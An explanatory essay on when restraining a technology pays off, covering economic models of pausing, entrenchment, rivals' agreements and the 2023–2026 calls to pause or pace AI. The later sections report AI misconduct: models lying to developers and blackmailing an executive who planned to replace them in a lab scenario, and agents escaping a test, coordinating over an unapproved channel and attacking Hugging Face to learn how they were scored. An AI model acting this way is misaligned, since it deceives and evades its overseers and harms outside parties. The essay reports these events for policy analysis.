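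The compilers of these collections chose cases that suited their purposes. The European Environment Agency wanted to encourage precaution and collected disasters, while its critics collected scares. Maas and AI Impacts both wanted to know whether people could hold back advanced AI, which gave them a reason to look for cases where people had held back other technologies. This doesn't make their histories wrong, but it means that counting cases across the lists can't give a success rate.

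### Findings that hold up

These problems matter least for claims about what is possible, because those need only a few sound examples. People have given up technologies they wanted before anyone was hurt, as the biologists did in 1974, so restraint is possible in principle. The Soviet programme shows that a government can sign an agreement to stop and still continue, and asbestos shows that injuries don't guarantee a quick response.

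The claim that usefulness matters is also fairly well supported, because it explains failures as well as successes. Governments let the balloon ban lapse as aircraft became valuable, and they have kept the laser ban while most armies could do without the weapon. Substitutes also make restraint easier. Underground tests helped the nuclear powers accept the 1963 treaty, and better hygiene limited the harm from holding back food irradiation.

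Officials were too slow to restrict dangerous products in the European Environment Agency's histories, and too slow to allow beneficial ones in AI Impacts' cases. The likeliest explanation for both is that officials tend to leave things as they are, because changing them carries more risk of blame. Asbestos and leaded petrol were already on sale, so inaction let them continue, whereas a new reactor or a trial that infects volunteers needs permission first, so inaction stops it. The two collections' authors have opposite sympathies, so this pattern is harder to dismiss as a product of how they chose their cases. The same tendency also helps to explain why a short budget rider has been enough to stop trials of edited embryos in the United States.

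## What is gained and lost by waiting for evidence of harm?

Waiting for evidence can mean using a technology in the meantime or holding it back. Governments allowed the use of asbestos and leaded petrol for decades while proof of harm accumulated. In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the danger. According to economists, whether holding back is worthwhile depends mostly on how much people will learn by doing so. In the meantime, technologies also gain users and defenders, and the benefit of breaking an agreement to hold back may grow.

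### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, found that the usual way of weighing an irreversible project leaves out the value of being able to respond to later information. Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley to build a dam. An analyst averages the good and bad forecasts, finds that the benefits exceed the costs, and recommends building. But if the government waits and then learns that the dam would be a mistake, it can still cancel the project, whereas it can't restore a flooded valley.

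Waiting can have what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment cannot be reversed, and people can learn more by waiting. If they will know no more next year than they do now, they gain nothing by waiting and lose a year of benefits.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the result in a two-period model. Building brings a known benefit in the first period and either a further benefit or a loss in the second. A government that builds at once must accept either outcome, while one that waits gives up the first period's benefit but builds only if it learns that the second period will bring a benefit. Waiting is therefore better if the possible loss, multiplied by its probability, is larger than the benefit given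 up. The benefit given up can easily be the larger of the two, in which case building at once is better. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 paper to stress that irreversibility counts against a project without ruling it out.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. The OECD points out that spending on specialised equipment may be impossible to recover, so a factory that installs expensive pollution controls may not get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Irreversibility therefore gives governments a reason to delay regulation as well as a reason to delay the technology.

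### How much a pause has to teach

To see what a pause must achieve to be worthwhile, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, using it causes a single loss of 300, and people stop using it once the harm is evident.

Starting now yields 10 in the first period and another 10 in the second if the technology is safe. The second gain is worth 9.5 on average, and the expected loss is 5% of 300, or 15. Starting now is therefore worth 10 + 9.5 − 15 = 4.5.

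If they pause for one period instead, they lose the first 10 but researchers have time to look for the danger. Assume that the research never condemns a safe technology. The value of the pause then depends on the chance that researchers would detect a real danger:

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 19.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Pause, with an 80% chance of detecting a real danger | 9.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
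| Pause, with a 50% chance | 9.75 | 7.5 | 2.25 |

A pause is worthwhile only if the research done during it has more than about a 66% chance of detecting a real danger, so a 50% chance is too low. Adding more periods doesn't change this threshold, because each extra period adds the same 9.5 to both choices.

A regulator who treats every worrying result as final can easily lose more than the pause saved, because a false alarm costs more the longer the technology would have been useful. If the research has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm, pausing is better than starting now as long as the chance of wrongly judging a safe technology harmful is below about 22%. If the technology could have been useful for ten periods instead of two, and people abandon it for good after a false alarm, that limit falls to about 2.5%.

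The 1925 halt in leaded petrol sales was unlikely to reveal harm, because a seven-month inquiry could hardly detect a chronic disease. The recombinant DNA moratorium also produced few measurements of the danger, but it gave biologists time to design weaker bacteria, which would make an accident less serious. In the example, if people learned during a pause how to cut the loss from 300 to 100, the pause would be worth 5, slightly more than starting at once, even if they still had no idea whether the technology was harmful.

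### When expected knowledge is a reason to carry on

Expecting science to improve is not always a reason to be more careful until it does. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* by comparing two societies that use the same possibly toxic substance and face the same risk. The damage depends on total past use, as it does with a gas that builds up in the air. The society that expects researchers to learn more about the danger should not always use less of the substance now than the society that doesn't.

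Expected research has two opposite effects on how much a society uses today. It makes the society better off on average, because people can cut back if the news is bad and carry on if it is good. A society that expects to be better off worries less about the future and so uses more now. But research also makes the future more variable, because people will respond to whatever they learn, and a prudent society prepares for that by using less now.

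The second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. If *v* is the satisfaction people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. In the version of the model economists use most, the condition holds only if people would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them, expecting better science is by itself a reason to use more of the substance now.

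Gollier and colleagues find that irreversibility always counts in favour of caution. If nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays, bad news may come too late to act on. In one of their simulations, with people who would accept the doubling-or-halving bet, the prospect of good information cut present use from 10 units to 4, and adding irreversibility cut it to less than 2. For people who are more averse to risk, the prospect of information raises present use while irreversibility lowers it, and either effect can be larger.

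Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the case for acting early because we expect to learn more has a "weak economic basis" once we count these other effects. That case is strongest for pollutants such as CFCs, which stay in the air for decades, and weaker when the harm ends soon after people stop the activity that causes it.

### Learning from use

So far we have assumed that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, so a complete halt can leave them as ignorant as before. For example, an oil company cannot learn whether there is oil off the Californian coast without drilling some wells. Fisher and Hanemann, who were defending Fisher's own result, think independent learning is more common when the question is about environmental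 damage, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. They add that even when people have to learn by doing, they may learn most of what they need to know from a small trial.

Researchers can sometimes study a technology's risks while its use is halted, but not always. Chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone without releasing more CFCs, but biologists could test the fear behind the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA only by doing the kind of experiment they had been asked to defer. A halt can therefore last longer than necessary because it prevents the experience that would show it to be unnecessary.

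Economists disagree about AI largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

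The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and that, if it does, it will take 20 years on average. They also assume an even chance that a sector can't switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. After 20 years without a disaster, people should still put the chance of one at about 8%.

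Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that its potential for damage grows faster along with its benefits. The other is that most of its value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

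Private firms adopt the technology too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their model supports limits on use more than a halt in research, because it assumes the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it. They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and the numbers above are illustrations rather than estimates.

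In the model in Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people learn about AI's harms by using it, not just by letting time pass. The more people use it, the likelier they are to discover any harm. It can therefore make sense to use a technology even when its expected harm at first exceeds its benefit. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. Using it for one period loses 2 on average. If widespread use in that period reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can stop if it is. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and they can gain another 10, which adds 6 on average. The expected total over the two periods is 4, compared with zero for never starting.

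Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone using the technology. The prospect of learning then changes the best speed of adoption as follows:

| How people learn | If they can give up AI later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

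Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, which act in much the same way outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it could also give them personal tutoring. A short trial might detect only the discouragement.

The case for learning by use is strong when the first harms are small enough to survive and people can stop quickly. A factory accident can teach a great deal, and its harm, though terrible, is limited. With mirror bacteria, the first clear evidence of harm might be the catastrophe itself. In the earlier example, people who start now also learn by use, but in the bad case they lose 300 in the process.

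### The risks of precaution

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to any general rule that people should avoid risky activities until someone has proved them safe. Regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a strict version of the rule, which he calls "literally paralyzing", would forbid every option. He argues that people think the rule gives them guidance because they look at only some of the risks. For example, they notice the dangers of a new drug but overlook the patients who go without it.

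The calculation above began with a 5% chance of harm, but for a new technology that figure may be little more than a guess. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, a common suggestion is the "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a later paper, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that the rule can be reasonable but shows that it can go badly wrong. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, and nobody knows the odds, a regulator following the rule would ban it. In a pandemic, the rule might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

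He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. People can often roughly answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He also notes that philosophers once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for the maximin rule, and that both examples now look badly dated.

An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues instead that AI is a prime example of a technology for which the maximin rule makes sense, because there is a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can yet estimate the costs and benefits well. This view is compatible with Sunstein's own two questions. They also make a temporary halt easier to defend than a permanent ban, since a one-year pause gives up only one year's benefits. That advantage disappears if the pause is hard to end, as the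 recombinant DNA rules were.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds that the two principles are compatible in their weaker forms, although rival interest groups invoke them in debates about AI. In those forms, both require regulators to account for all the losses their mistakes would cause. That is sensible, but regulators who agree on this method can still disagree completely about how large the losses would be.

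### Events that get people's attention

The economic models assume that someone will act on the evidence once it exists, but a government may ignore good evidence for decades and then respond to a single disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this by arguing that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood usually develop independently. When all three come together, they open a brief "window of opportunity" in which new policy becomes likely. Political scientists call a disaster that can open this window a focusing event, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes as sudden, rare and harmful. Focusing events can reveal both past failures and future dangers, and they bring people together to demand a response.

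Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which differed greatly. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, whose damage was easy to see and caused public outrage, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, according to Birkland, because its effects were intangible and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. Birkland has since warned against assuming that a disaster makes a problem clearer and so brings the right policy sooner.

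The cases of restraint support that warning. An event that reveals harm is most useful to people who already have a workable proposal. The bans on leaded petrol after the Bayway deaths did not last, partly because nobody had a settled plan for replacing the additive. By contrast, governments already had draft limits to argue about when the ozone hole was discovered.

An event's size is also a poor measure of the danger. Sunstein describes how people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, which is why air crashes get far more attention than heat waves. Focusing events therefore make restraint more likely when harms are sudden and visible. Gradual harms may never produce such an event, so waiting for one could mean never acting. Lead built up slowly in millions of children without causing a single event that could make the front page, and most asbestos victims fell ill decades after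 breathing the dust.

An established industry can also control how people understand a problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 theory of "policy monopolies", in which one group controls both how an issue is defined and access to the institutions that decide it. Policy then hardly changes until the monopoly breaks down. The theory fits leaded petrol well, since independent scientists, rather than a disaster, ended the industry's control over how the problem was understood.

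### How a technology becomes entrenched

In Collingridge's dilemma, late control is difficult because the technology has become entrenched, through several processes that reinforce each other. Companies build factories and train workers for one product. Customers then buy things that depend on it. Carmakers, for example, designed more powerful engines that needed leaded petrol. Production gets cheaper with practice, so alternatives that once competed on equal terms fall behind. Sales also pay for research, lawyers and lobbyists, and the people who would lose from a ban are easier to organise than the larger number who would each gain a little.

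Technical choices can become fixed before anyone knows which is safest. Gans cites the history of nuclear power, in which military needs led to reactor designs that were not the best for safety or efficiency. He sees a similar danger in AI, where companies and scientists compete on the same benchmarks and so concentrate on a few approaches. If a harm then appears, there may be no well-developed alternative to switch to. He proposes funding research on neglected approaches while the main one is still spreading.

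Restricting a technology also becomes harder once people are used to it. Sunstein points out that people dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain. Before a technology arrives, this tendency favours caution, because the technology's dangers look like losses and its benefits are only possible gains. Once people have the technology, giving it up feels like a loss, so the same tendency favours keeping it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

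In the two-period example, suppose there is an even chance that people can't give up the harmful technology and suffer the loss of 300 again in the second period. Starting now is then worth −2.75 instead of 4.5. A pause is worth the same as before, because no further period follows in which people could be trapped. The pause now only has to be better than giving up the technology altogether, so it is worthwhile if research has at least about a 34% chance of detecting a real danger, down from 66%. The risk of entrenchment makes even fairly weak research worth waiting for, if the pause comes before the technology spreads.

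Entrenched companies don't always oppose restraint. DuPont gave up CFCs when it had something else to sell. But other entrenched companies would also need a substitute, and someone has to develop it.

### When rivals won't wait

A single decision-maker can weigh the benefits of a pause against its drawbacks. When there are several rivals, each may prefer that everyone pause and still have a reason to continue. Gollier and Treich (2003) find that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is a global problem. Whoever holds back bears all the losses from doing so but shares the benefits with everyone else.

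Game theory gives a condition for overcoming this. In a simple model, two rivals decide in each period whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets C. If both race, each gets D. If only one races, it gets T, the temptation payoff. Each promises to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever.

A rival that keeps the agreement gets C in every period, while a defector gets T once and D from then on. Let patience be the weight a rival gives to the next period compared with this one, from 0 for someone who cares only about today to 1 for someone who cares about both equally. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if patience is at least

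(T − C) / (T − D).

The top line is what a defector gains immediately. The bottom line adds what it loses in each later period. Suppose that holding back is always worth 4:

| Situation | T | C | D | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Late, with a bigger prize | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Late, with proof that racing is ruinous | 12 | 4 | −8 | 0.4 |

Waiting makes an agreement harder to keep if only the prize grows, but can make it easier to keep if people also learn that a race would be disastrous. That evidence has to lower the value of mutual racing by enough to offset the larger prize. If the prize rises from 6 to 12, for example, the value of mutual racing has to fall from 2 to below −4 before rivals are better able to keep an agreement than they were at the start.

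The nuclear powers' experience roughly fits this pattern. By 1963, the Cuban crisis had made an arms race look worse, and underground testing had reduced the reward for breaking a ban on atmospheric tests. The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs directly. Its trade limits lowered the reward for breaking the agreement (T), and its fund for developing countries raised the payoff from cooperating (C).

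The condition shows only that an agreement could last. Two rivals who expect each other to race will both race, however patient they are, so someone still has to persuade them to start cooperating. Rivals who look ahead may also abandon an early agreement. A rival with a patience of 0.7 could keep the early agreement in the table but not the late one, where the prize is bigger. If both rivals know when the agreement will collapse, neither can punish the other for defecting just before then, which gives each a reason to defect even earlier.

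The model also assumes that each side sees a defection at once. If cheating stays hidden for two periods, the patience needed rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 in the early case and from 0.8 to about 0.89 in the late one. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years. A rival that wrongly believes the other has cheated may also end an agreement that both were keeping. With more than two parties, there are more possible defectors, and it's harder to punish one without hurting the rest.

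Another assumption is that a lone defector still benefits after everyone has learned that racing is ruinous. That makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, as with an arms race. But if the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, a defector harms itself too. The temptation to defect then shrinks as evidence of the danger improves, and once T falls below C there is no reason to defect. Rivals may still disagree about whether the evidence is that strong, and the one that doubts it most will be the most likely to carry on.

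The threat of future punishment also disappears if one party can gain a permanent lead by breaking the agreement once. That party never has to face a race with the others, so caring about the future gives it no reason to hold back. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed spreading atomic plants over several countries to prevent such a lead.

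## What has become of the calls to pause or slow AI since 2023?

In 2023 thousands of people, most of them outside the leading AI companies, asked those companies to stop training stronger models for six months, and none did. In September 2026 the heads of the same companies called for slower development, but not a pause. Since then the companies have promised audits, two have let in outside evaluators, and one has disclosed a delay of at least six weeks. No law yet limits how fast they may improve their models.

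### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable halt by all key developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter listed human germline modification among the technologies that society had already paused.

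No company stopped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the letter lacked technical detail and that his company was not training GPT-5 anyway. In May, Google announced that it was training its first Gemini model. Musk had just founded his own AI company, xAI, which released a chatbot that November. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, so the release record alone could give the false impression that companies had complied.

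Some researchers who study the harms of existing systems, such as bias and the exploitation of workers, complained that the letter drew attention to imaginary future machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

The signatories worried most that people would lose control of AI systems, which in 2023 was a conjecture. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own or sustain a deception, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

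He has a point about technical research, since a pause is worth little if researchers have nothing to learn from it. But the signatories also wanted time to write rules, and that work didn't require stronger models. Companies now say they can't slow down safely without a way to check on each other, and they could have started working on one in 2023.

The letter did make the subject respectable. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, but neither the statement nor the summit led to a slowdown.

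### A ban until two conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a shorter and more radical text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would end only with broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing had set two very similar conditions.

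The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, but more than 100,000 people have since added their names.

By then, researchers running laboratory tests had caught models lying to their developers and, in one invented scenario, blackmailing an executive who planned to replace them. This evidence barely reached the precursor stage, because a model's behaviour in a contrived test doesn't show what it will do in ordinary use.

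### Anthropic's two positions in early 2026

In January 2026 Amodei was still against stopping AI or slowing it substantially, which he called "fundamentally untenable" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. He did allow for a modest slowdown, in which the United States could gain a lead of a few years by denying China advanced chips, then use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

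In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark took a different position in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that it had not happened but might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. The length of software task that leading models could reliably finish had been doubling every seven months, and was now doubling about every four. People still chose which problems to work on, but Claude was getting better at that too.

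In the June statement, Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause, though some headlines made it sound as if they were calling for a pause. Anthropic expected to use that option only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Favaro and Clark thought verification would be harder than in arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. They conceded that one laboratory could stop by itself immediately, but thought this would mostly change who was in front.

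Some critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think Anthropic's appeal was "a genuine call to slow down". In February, the company had replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a looser one that no longer committed it to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Critics in *What’s Happening Now* described this as scrapping the policy. Anthropic had found its promise too hard to keep while rivals carried on, which is consistent with what it said in June about needing others to stop too.

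### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents broke out of the test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from each other, had been communicating on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

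Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. The incident did minor harm to Hugging Face and was a precursor to the larger danger of losing control of AI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", meaning an incident that shows a danger is real without causing the full harm feared. Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

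The incident had political effects beyond the industry. In September the UN's scientific panel on AI cited it when warning that safeguards were "unravelling", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

But the break-in can't fully explain why the company heads called for a slower pace, because they did so nearly two months later. Employees of the leading companies had published their own statement on pacing in July, and in August the blog Noahpinion carried the Institute for Progress' *should we pace ai self improvement*. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science echoed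 him.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also attributes these calls partly to an Anthropic report on people who had tried to use Claude for research that could help to make biological weapons. He adds that more scientists had given warnings, and more people had used AI and seen how capable it was. Amodei listed the acceleration of AI research before the break-in when he gave his reasons. The break-in probably mattered most because it confirmed what many people in the industry already feared.

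### The company heads ask for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the same sort of access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
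2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

The third step has its own levels, according to Huamani and Chan. Amodei thought the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast."

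Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed within a day. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already promised, a few days earlier, to support international methods for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Altman stressed that pacing didn't mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety checks take time and money, which he thought well worth spending.

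The difference between pacing and pausing had already confused people over the summer. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can switch the engine off. Another commentator quoted there liked the aim but had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

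Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and President Trump both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. The companies also had financial reasons not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the weekend's announcements. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

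The evidence had improved at each step since 2023, though it never got past a precursor of the main harm:

| Call | Request | What people knew | Stage for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | A proposed mechanism | Conjecture |
| Statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Deceptive behaviour in laboratory tests | Early precursor |
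| Anthropic, June 2026 | Create the option of a verified pause | AI was speeding up its own development | Precursor |
| Company heads, September 2026 | Slow the pace of improvement | Agents had escaped a test and attacked an outside company | Precursor, with a near miss |

### Declarations, an accord and a proposed compact

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes what happened when world leaders met at the UN in New York the following week. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

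On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI. The White House called it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that it left open the possibility of later legislation. At the ceremony, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

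Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after opposing a slowdown because the commitments cover how companies check their models, not how fast they improve them.

The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are the first deadlines in this history that would let outsiders tell whether a company had missed them.

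Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far this is only a plan to negotiate. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, also took a modest step in September when they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

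### Evaluators, and a delay of six weeks

Companies have carried out their commitment to embed evaluators more fully than any other. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. It can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

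In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The last would let the government hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

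The speed limit is the most original of the five. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. This would slow the loop of AI helping to build better AI, while still letting the company sell and study the model. A general rule against self-improvement would be harder to define, because companies have used AI for small parts of AI development for years and nobody knows exactly where the dangerous part starts.

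Amodei also said that Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period for each new model that advanced the frontier. The company had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the dates as November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

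The delay seems to be the first time since 2023 that a leading company has publicly put off training a frontier model for the sake of safety. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who forecast AI development, modeled the effects of the measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. These are median estimates from a highly uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the training delay.

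### Twice as fast

Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing models. By the time Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, it had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that autumn.

On 5 November, METR published an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Its main conclusion, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the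 trend within a year.

The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Readers also can't check most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

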